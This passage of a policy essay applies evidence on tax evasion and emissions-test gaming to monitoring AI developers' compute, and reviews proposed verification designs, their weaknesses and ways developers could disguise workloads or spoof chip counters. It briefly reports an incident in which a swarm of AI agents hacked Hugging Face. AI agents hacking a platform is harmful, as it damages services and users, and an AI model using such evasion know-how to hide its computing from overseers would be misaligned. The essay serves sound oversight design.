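The Danish results are a strong argument for getting compute usage figures from cloud providers. They don't imply that developers will hide 37 per cent of their compute. A self-employed person can leave a payment out of a tax return without telling anyone, but a large training run involves engineers, accountants and suppliers. Research summarised by VoxDev, a development economics site, shows that under-reporting becomes harder to sustain as more employees and business partners know about it. But a developer may gain far more from under-reporting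 than a Danish taxpayer, and may be able to pay people well for their silence.

### Ecuador and the costs nobody could check

Third-party reports work less well if they cover only part of what a company declares. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied the first large-scale use of these reports by Ecuador's tax authority. In 2011 and 2012, the authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct their returns because they had reported less revenue than their customers, banks and other sources indicated. The returns were for earlier years, so the firms could change only what they reported.

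Most firms did not respond to the emailed notice, and only 11 to 19 per cent in each round filed a correction. Some never received the email. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to respond only if an official had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive to do for every firm.

The firms that raised their reported revenue also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit hardly changed. Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the notices brought in about $2 million in tax. If costs had stayed the same, the firms that filed corrections would have owed about $23 million more.

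Honest mistakes probably don't explain this. Of the firms that received notices, 28 per cent had originally reported no revenue, and so many firms are unlikely to have forgotten a whole year's business. Firms also tended to report higher costs in the categories that were hardest to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs". Some of these costs may have been real expenses that the firms had left out earlier to look smaller, so the study can't establish exactly how much of the increase was false.

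Compute rules have similar categories, such as the work that the EU excludes from a developer's total. If a regulator confronts a developer with billing records that show more chip-hours than its report implies, the developer may accept the figure and attribute the difference to excluded work, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. The regulator should therefore audit the excluded categories first whenever a developer has to revise its total.

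In two of the three rounds of notices, the authority told each firm how much revenue it had found. More than a third of the firms that filed corrections then reported exactly that amount, and firms that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents per dollar of the discrepancy. In the other round, the notice gave no figure, and firms added only 36 cents per dollar. The authority's figures were incomplete, so firms that matched them were probably still hiding some revenue.

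Naming the figure led firms to make larger corrections, but it also showed them how much the tax authority knew. A compute regulator might do better to ask for a full account before revealing its own evidence. If the account conflicts with the evidence, the regulator learns something about the developer's honesty. It would still have to disclose the evidence before imposing a fine, so that the developer could contest it.

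Ecuador's tax authority had limited power to follow up, while the European Commission can impose much larger penalties on developers that ignore its requests. But the Commission would still need staff who could judge whether a particular week of chip time was really used for a failed experiment.

### Paper trails in Chile

Chile's value added tax (VAT) gives some firms a reason to report on each other. A firm pays VAT on the difference between its sales and its purchases, so it wants a receipt for everything it buys. That receipt is also evidence of the seller's income. Final consumers can't deduct anything, so they have no reason to ask for a receipt.

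In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested whether these records reduce evasion, using an experiment with 445,734 firms. The tax authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, saying that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Over the next four months, the median VAT declared by these firms was 7.6 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect had disappeared after about 15 months. A letter about the authority's website had no clear effect, so firms were responding to the threat of an audit and not just to official mail.

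Among firms that sold both to consumers and to other businesses, the letter increased reported sales to consumers but had no clear effect on reported sales to businesses. Pomeranz suggests that firms were already reporting most of their business sales because an auditor could check those against the buyer's records. The authority could usually see these records only during an audit, but the possibility of a check seems to have been enough to deter under-reporting. Cloud providers might therefore deter some under-reporting by keeping good usage records, even if they sent regulators only a small part of them.

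Spanish firms reacted more to extra monitoring in sectors with better records, which seems to conflict with the earlier result, but both can be true. Records make each auditor more effective, so firms with something to hide have more reason to avoid auditors. However, if records have already discouraged most evasion, a warning can change little. A regulator can't tell in advance which effect will dominate among AI developers.

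In a second Chilean experiment, the tax authority warned half of 5,600 very small firms it suspected of evasion that an audit was coming. The warned firms' suppliers then became about four percentage points more likely to declare higher VAT than a year earlier, but their customers did not. This is consistent with the warned firms starting to insist on receipts for their purchases. The authority audited only 27 per cent of the firms because of administrative delays and an earthquake, so the estimate is less certain than the larger experiment's.

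The Chilean system depends on buyers and sellers having opposite interests. A cloud provider wants to bill for every chip-hour and its customer wants to pay for as few as possible, so the number on the bill is probably accurate. But neither gains by recording what the chips were used for, and their interests are less opposed when the provider owns part of the developer renting the chips, or is itself the developer. A regulator might find another check in the developer's tax return, where the developer has good reason to claim all its spending on compute as a business expense. If it reports a large expense to the tax authority and a small compute total to the AI regulator, it will need to explain the difference.

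Pomeranz warns that threatening letters won't keep working unless real audits follow. This matters even more when there are only a few developers, because they can easily find out from each other whether anyone has been audited.

### When splitting is itself a crime

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. They must also add together cash transactions that they know one person made on the same day. The reports give investigators a record of large cash movements, which can help them trace drug money and unreported income. A customer isn't accused of anything, and doesn't owe anything, because of a report.

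A customer could still avoid the report by making smaller deposits on different days. In the early 1980s, American courts disagreed about whether this was illegal, because the duty to report belonged to the bank, not the customer. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to evade the report, even if the money comes from a legal source. The offence, called structuring, carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

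The law punishes deliberate splitting because a bare threshold fails the splitting condition from economic theory, and lowering the threshold would flood the authorities with reports on ordinary customers. The penalty discourages people from avoiding the threshold while allowing it to stay high.

Deliberate evasion proved difficult to separate from ordinary behaviour. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who had used several banks to pay a gambling debt, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that a customer knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

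The tax authority could also seize money without charging anyone if it suspected the money had been structured. In 2013 it took about $35,000 from Terry Dehko, who ran a grocery store in Michigan. Dehko's insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000, so he had a good reason to make frequent small deposits. The government eventually returned the money. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax reported that the money was lawful in about nine out of ten structuring cases it had sampled. By then the tax authority had promised to stop most seizures of lawful money, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019.

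A compute rule could do the same. Cloud providers may have to report large workloads, but the customer decides how to divide the work, so the law has to apply to the customer as well. Otherwise a customer that deceives several honest providers might not break any rule.

Developers train small models, stop runs early and use several providers for ordinary reasons, including price and chip availability, so a series of jobs just below a limit would not by itself prove evasion. Regulators should respond by asking questions, and perhaps by requiring a report of the combined total, but not with an immediate fine or loss of access. Penalties would be easier to justify when a customer has hidden the connection between its jobs or lied about it.

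The largest developers can defend themselves against a mistaken accusation far better than a grocer can, but smaller companies may not be able to. A start-up that lost access to its chips during an investigation could run out of money before it cleared its name.

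## What emissions reporting shows about tests, monitors and auditors

Researchers who study tax evasion rarely know what a firm really earned. Pollution is easier to check because an outsider with the right instrument can measure it as it leaves the chimney or exhaust pipe. Several studies have compared what polluters, auditors and officials reported with independent readings of the same pollution.

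### Tests that car makers could prepare for

Regulators used to approve new car models almost entirely on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had engineers at West Virginia University fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on American roads. The council expected low emissions because American limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, were stricter than Europe's. Two of the cars were Volkswagens whose models had passed the laboratory test, but on the road they emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

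After more than a year of offering American regulators technical explanations, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that software in its cars recognised the laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including almost 600,000 in the United States, where the earliest were 2009 models. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,000 per American car. Buying back and repairing cars cost it far more. Volkswagen presumably thought detection was very unlikely, and nobody detected the software for about six years.

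The EU was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. It made the test compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Engineers drive the car through ordinary traffic with portable instruments, so its software can't recognize the test from a fixed sequence of speeds. But the results vary with traffic, hills and weather, so the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later reduced this to 1.43 times. A regulator that replaces a predictable test with a realistic one will probably need to allow a similar margin.

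One company's fraud shows that a fixed test can mislead regulators for years if nobody takes the same measurements outside the test, though it can't show how common cheating was. A compute regulator would have this problem if it judged a data centre by a demonstration at an agreed time, since the operator could run permitted work until the inspectors left.

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) studies the European car market more broadly. European rules and taxes depend on a car's official carbon emissions. Those emissions are proportional to the fuel the car burns, so Reynaert and Sallee could compare the official figures with the fuel that drivers actually used.

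Some gap between official and on-road fuel consumption is normal, because drivers use air conditioning, carry luggage and sit in traffic. But the gap grew once manufacturers had a reason to lower the official figure, which is evidence of gaming. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, a research summary from the Cato Institute, puts the average gap for 2014 models at more than 50 per cent, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would use more than 6. About 65 per cent of the improvement in fuel economy recorded in the laboratory after the policy began was false. The summary values the missing emission cuts across Europe at $1.2 billion a year at $40 per ton, which implies about 30 million tons a year.

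Some newer engines may do better in roller tests than on roads without anyone intending it, and fuel records cannot fully distinguish this effect from deliberate gaming. Much of the gaming may also have been lawful, because the rules left manufacturers some freedom in how they prepared a car for the test.

Car buyers seem to have gained from the gaming. It misled them about fuel costs, but it was cheaper than building a more efficient car, and manufacturers passed some of the saving on in lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers were better off under a wide range of assumptions, even when they believed the false figures. The extra emissions harmed everyone else. These results come from a model and depend on how much of the saving reached buyers.

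AI customers could be in the same position. The EU's AI Act lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider, but a company has little reason to complain if it pays less because the provider avoided its duties.

### Days when nobody is measuring

American counties have to keep particle pollution below national limits. Measuring it has mostly required collecting filters by hand and analysing them in a laboratory, so the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure only one day in six. The agency publishes each year's measurement dates in advance.

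Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to measure pollution on the other five days. The data covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was about the same on each of the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, monitored day. It averaged 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

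Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the pattern is difficult to explain innocently. Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to game the calendar. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around a group of more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When sites on the six-day calendar closed, the gap around them disappeared.

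The gap between unmonitored and monitored days was much larger than average where a county was at risk of breaking the limit. It was more than 7 per cent after a month in which fine-particle pollution had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a monitor in such a county records an average of 14.5, and pollution is 7 per cent higher on the five unmonitored days, the true average is about 15.3, which is over the limit.

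Polluters don't seem to have moved their emissions to unmonitored days. When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it used to monitor and hardly changed on the rest. In compute governance, this kind of gaming would probably shift the work to another time, because a developer that pauses a training run during an inspection still has to do the same amount of computing later.

The satellite data don't show who was responsible for the gap. The satellite takes one snapshot of each area at about 10:30 a.m., and the legal limits apply to counties, not factories. Zou found that local governments were 10 per cent more likely to start a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. But the chance of a warning starting on any given day was only about 1 per cent, so warnings can't explain most of the gap.

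Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These plants run at about 60 per cent of capacity, so they can easily reschedule production, unlike a coal power station that runs day and night. An AI company with spare chips would have similar freedom to reschedule its computing.

Measuring more often seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. Measuring on random days, which the theory of inspection games would support, is hard to arrange because technicians need notice to collect the filters, and local officials who receive that notice may pass it on.

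Zou therefore favours instruments that run continuously. Continuous measurement is easier with chips than with filters, since Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second without measurably slowing the work. Visits to data centres will still need a schedule, and the regulator will have to keep it secret from local staff and contractors as well as the developer.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

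Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the samples.

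Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a package of reforms for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
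- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors, judged by these back-checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the limit for airborne particles. They had put 73 per cent of the plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Tax researchers found the same kind of bunching among Spanish firms, but the researchers in Gujarat had independent measurements and did not need to estimate a curve.

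Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reforms cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors. The reforms didn't eliminate false reporting. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

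The plants with reformed audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the average effect, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings.

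The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if audited honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Better audits seem to change behaviour mainly where a regulator acts on the results.

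The experiment can't show which reform was responsible for the results, because the reformed plants got them as a package and the sample was too small to test each separately. The reforms probably depend on each other. An auditor who gets higher pay without any checks can simply keep the extra money. If back-checks are the only change, a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor it can find. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

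Accuracy pay is the only reform with some evidence of its own effect, because it started a year after the others. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations. But no group had the other reforms without accuracy pay that year, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the rise.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results could weaken over time, for instance if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

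A law that requires independent audits of AI developers, as New York's proposed second RAISE Act would, should therefore specify who chooses the auditor and who pays. Back-checks would be harder to arrange for AI training than they were in Gujarat. A textile plant keeps producing waste water, so a second team can sample it ten days later. Once a training run ends, a second auditor can only examine the records or repeat parts of the run, so the law would also have to make developers keep what the auditor needs to do either.

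### Readings that pass through interested hands

Chinese cities used to collect their own air-pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials had reason to report clean air because their promotion depended partly on meeting targets. From about 2012 the government connected monitoring stations to a system that transmits readings in real time and raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent.

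In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied 654 stations in 123 cities. They found that reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 per cent as soon as a city's stations were connected to the new system, and stayed higher. The working-paper version (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) expresses the rise as a share of the average after the change, so a station that reported 100 under the new system would have reported about 65 under the old one.

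The equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so new instruments cannot explain the jump. Satellite readings showed no jump at the same time, which suggests that the air had not changed. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found them robust. With different weather data, they found a jump in the satellite readings for some stations, but it was too small to matter.

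Under-reporting varied greatly between cities. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) found a statistically significant increase in reported pollution in 33 of the 74 cities for which the researchers made separate estimates. Under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. The study cannot separate the effect of inventing numbers from that of leaving out the dirtiest hours. The new system also came with a rule requiring 20 hours of readings for a valid daily average, up from 12, so some of the increase may reflect more complete data.

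More accurate readings also seem to have helped. *Informed Enforcement* found that China's air-pollution monitors led officials to act against local firms more often and to choose their targets better, and that total pollution fell.

Sending readings directly to the central government removed the chance to edit them, but they could still be influenced in other ways. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of a monitor, though they think this may be uncommon. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds that air pollution drops noticeably around the time cities sign other contracts with the companies assigned to operate and maintain their stations. This would fit cities buying favourable treatment. If so, random assignment of the kind used in Gujarat isn't enough when the monitored party can later become the monitor's customer. An AI auditor that also sells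 consulting to developers would have the same conflict of interest.

Signed readings from a chip would work much like the automated stations. The owner could no longer rewrite the numbers, but it could still disguise the workload that produced them.

### Power stations and satellites

An automated instrument may be less reliable when it belongs to the polluter. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 Chinese firms had to publish hourly readings from instruments in their own chimneys. In July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power stations fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in the "key regions", which were the most polluted and populous.

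*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) uses readings from 256 power stations in four provinces and compares some of them with satellite data. Because a satellite detects sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, the comparison covers only 35 stations, each with at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres. The table gives the results, converted from logarithms to percentages.

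| Where the power station was | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in its own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | No change |

The satellite readings should fall by a smaller percentage than the stations' own figures, since they include pollution from other sources. But if the stations in the key regions had really cut their emissions by 40 per cent, the satellite readings there should still have fallen, by about 28 per cent if the ratio between the two falls was the same as in the other regions.

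The estimate for the key regions uses only 190 monthly observations. Its margin of error allows for a real fall of up to about 17 per cent in the satellite readings, so some stations may well have become cleaner. The estimated fall in the stations' own readings is also imprecise.

Other explanations are possible. A power station could have shifted work to dirtier units that had no instrument, which would have made every published reading accurate but unrepresentative. Nearby factories could have started polluting more, but their own readings showed no sign of it. Stations in the key regions also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data, which is suspicious but not proof. Karplus and colleagues conclude only that manipulation is plausible.

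They also think it was far from universal. Just after the new limit took effect, stations in the key regions openly reported exceeding it about half of the time. In June 2016 nearly half of them still did not comply.

The penalties may have encouraged false reports. China had historically punished falsified data less severely than excess pollution, so a polluter that could not meet the limit risked less by lying than by reporting the excess. The EU's AI Act avoids this mistake, at least on paper, by setting the same maximum fine for misleading answers as for a provider's other breaches.

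A developer that runs its own chips and reads its own sensors is in much the same position as these power stations.

### What an outside instrument can measure

Compute has no real equivalent of the satellite. A power meter or probe can show how hard the chips are working, but compute rules often depend on what the work is for.

The same computation may or may not count towards a compute threshold, depending on its purpose, whereas a gram of sulphur dioxide counts the same whatever the power station was supplying.

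The emissions studies are therefore a better guide to rules about the amount of computing than to rules about its purpose. In the American remote-access rule, for example, they are more relevant to the limit on processing power than to the exemption for recommender systems.

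## Proposed monitoring systems that plan for gaming

Since outside instruments can't determine what a computation is for, most complete designs start with the developer's own records and add checks that would expose false ones. Nobody seems to have tried such a system on a company or state determined to beat it. Instead, the designers have listed possible attacks and worked out a defence against each. This is weaker evidence than a trial because it covers only the attacks they thought of.

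### Accounting for every chip-hour

Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by capping the share of a company's compute that may go toward making AI more capable. Because the cap depends on what compute is used for, a company would have to account for all its compute.

The company would log every workload and the chip-hours it used. For a research job, it would also record the owner, the type of chip, the code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer work, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text later went into training. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the work into "capabilities" and everything else. Research that makes AI both safer and more capable would count as capabilities.

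In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of a company's compute spent on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent after the change, while the share spent on serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The rest goes to misuse monitors, other research and idle chips.

The ratio used to convert between chips can change these shares. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for capabilities work and 100,000 newer chips to serve customers. Capabilities work takes 33 per cent of its compute if it counts each newer chip as two H100s, but 29 per cent if it counts each as two and a half. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could at least redo the calculation.

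About every two weeks, the company would publish the split, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that its auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 research projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a share m of the compute in that category is mislabelled, then

chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project ≈ 1 − (1 − m)³⁰

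The chance that the sample includes mislabelled compute is 96 per cent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, and 45 per cent if a fiftieth is. Over a year of reports, even the smaller amount would almost certainly appear in a sample. But someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description. The sample also leaves out compute that the company reports as idle or as serving customers, so the third-party auditor has to check those categories another way.

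### The 6 per cent estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They identify seven kinds of attack, five between the chips and the log and two between the log and the published figures. They particularly worry about companies relying on outside compute or classifying capabilities work as something else.

A company could do either without lying outright, so Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the company is doing neither. A company that did either anyway would then be making a false statement, which is easier to punish than a generous reading of a category. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports under the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel with heavier penalties.

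They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from AI Futures Project, which also published their plan, suggests what stronger auditing might involve. Auditors would have the same access as a privileged employee, and there would be whistleblower interviews and legal protection for staff. Companies would agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by outside AI systems, since either practice could turn serving customers into a source of training material.

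The 6 per cent is a designers' estimate, and nobody has measured such an error rate at a company. It can hold only if auditors confirm both that the compute they can see follows the claimed split and that the company has no other compute, two tasks that Lifland (2026) distinguishes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. If a company declared a million chips and kept another 64,000 out of the log, the hidden chips alone would account for the whole 6 per cent.

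The assumption of a complete inventory is more plausible in the United States than in China. An auditor can compare an American company's log with the chip makers' sales records. In China, those records would miss smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025.

An error of this size would matter most near the cap, which Dean and Larsen suggest setting at 15 per cent. If the error is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent for capabilities. That would still be a large cut from 66 per cent. Dean and Larsen estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year, but they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

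*How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule that would avoid some of the work of classifying research as safety or capabilities. A company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. If it used that compute for capabilities research, it would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little incentive to mislabel the work. The auditor would only have to check that the company had published it. However, companies may keep their best methods out of the research they have to publish, which would make it less relevant to their strongest models. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent and rise towards 25 per cent if the results were good.

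A rival design, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, rejects checking only total shares because they reveal too little about what each workload did. It calls for evidence of every workload, in a form that the operator can't later swap for something else. That is a much heavier requirement, but the design assumes that both sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. Total shares may be enough for a company that has on-site auditors and faces prosecution for lying to them.

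### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also plan for states that want to hide violations. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they consider rules on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. A verifier has to establish that the declared work happened as claimed and obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks.

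| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chip suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Check, from power use for example, that the declared work adds up to the total | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
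| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence from informants, computer networks and intercepted signals | Hard for third parties to verify |

In principle, a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expect that states could still get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances considerably. The three methods that rely on people need less preparation.

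Several imperfect checks can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that three independent checks each miss 30 per cent of violations. The share that escapes all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7 per cent. If all three miss the same violations because they share a weakness, the share stays at 30 per cent, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Even a small shared weakness can let many more violations escape. Suppose that each check still misses 30 per cent of violations, but 5 of those 30 points come from a weakness that defeats all three checks at once. About 6.7 per cent of violations then escape, two and a half times as many as before. A fourth check with the same weakness would reduce this only to 5.5 per cent, and adding more such checks could never bring it below 5 per cent. It would be better to spend the money on removing the shared weakness,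 especially as an evader will look for it.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but some depend on the same things. Network taps and power sensors both need protection from tampering, and both may need a trusted cluster to analyse what they record. Neither can observe chips at an undeclared site. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would both fail against a small, loyal group. Several sensors could also rely on the same recordings of permitted work, and Kimpson found that corrupt recordings can make a detector fail without warning.

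It is better to combine a physical measurement with information that doesn't pass through the same equipment or people. If an owner falsifies a power reading, a technician could still report it. The basic version of Dean and Larsen's proposal has fewer independent checks than it appears to, because the company produces the log, the classification and the project descriptions. Electricity bills, chip sales records and confidential interviews would add more than another review of the same log.

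### Which parts exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. "Near-term" mechanisms still need engineering work but not a scientific advance. The ratings are based on published work and use the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

Cloud billing records, coarse measurements of a site's power use, and workload classifiers for cooperative customers can be deployed now. Identity checks on cloud customers are rated near-term, mainly because providers would have to coordinate. The near-term rating also applies to power monitoring that can recognise AI work, and to classifiers that can withstand deliberate disguise. When the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested classifiers against disguised training. Researchers have since begun to do so on small machines.

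A meter inside the chip that counts operations for a regulator still needs research and development. The taxonomy compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each check a licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but they would have no single tamper-proof boundary around them.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure would watch everything entering and leaving the chip. It would be easier to protect physically, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
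- The counters that chips already have would be the cheapest option. They exist for debugging, though, and Saleh K. notes that someone with control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them.

On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement features built into hardware are among the least mature mechanisms in the taxonomy, but a treaty between rivals would need them most. By one estimate in the taxonomy, on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work started now, these mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chip making may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can easily regulate.

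Other assessments sound more optimistic. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers it possible to verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, if governments make a serious effort. One way would be to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides have checked. By contrast, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. These assessments differ mostly in how much cooperation they assume from the chips' owners.

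The taxonomy recommends that hardware designers aim for tamper-evident equipment, which reveals interference, rather than try to make tampering impossible. Nuclear inspectors already take this approach. It also helps to have a rule for what happens once interference is found. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. An agreement could also treat a broken seal this way, so that the verifier would not have to prove what the chips had computed while unobserved.

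### Secrets and the cost of auditing

A complete log of a company's workloads would reveal a lot about its research, making the log valuable to thieves and rival governments. An article in Lawfare suggests using privacy-preserving computation to address this problem in treaties. The owner of the data runs an agreed program on it and reveals only the result, and the other side can verify that the right program ran on the right data.

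*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies this idea to whole data centres. Taps would feed a sealed environment that releases only a report in a pre-agreed format. The design would eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Until those become practical, it relies on repeating computations, cross-checking the results and guarding the equipment. These methods protect what goes into the log, but they can't show that the log is complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* aims to prove that a cluster ran nothing undeclared. Others would have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

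Auditing on this scale is also expensive. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, investigated an incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them. If an audit every two weeks cost the same, the annual bill would be about $10 million. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a start-up could not. That is a good reason to follow Baker and colleagues in covering only very large uses of compute.

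METR also had to ask OpenAI several times to raise the limit on how much text its models would process. OpenAI eventually raised it from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, but a less cooperative company could slow an audit by ignoring such requests. An auditor should have computing resources that the company under investigation doesn't control.

### False accusations

Adding checks catches more violations but makes it more likely that an honest company will be accused. Suppose each of three independent checks catches 70 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest companies. The number of alarms a regulator requires before it acts then determines how many violations it catches and how many honest companies it accuses.

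| The regulator acts on | Violations caught | Honest companies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| At least two alarms | 78.4% | 0.7% |
| Three alarms | 34.3% | 0.01% |

The figure of 2.7 per cent escaping all three checks applies only if the regulator acts on every alarm, which also means acting on false alarms at one honest company in seven. A single alarm should therefore lead only to questions. Even several alarms can have one innocent cause, because an unusual workload could set off every sensor.

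Monitoring also has to allow for ordinary errors. The reports Dean and Larsen propose would list unresolved discrepancies, so a company that can't explain some of its compute could say so without admitting to a violation. If the same share of compute went unexplained in every report, the auditor would have grounds to look further.

### Who controls the monitors

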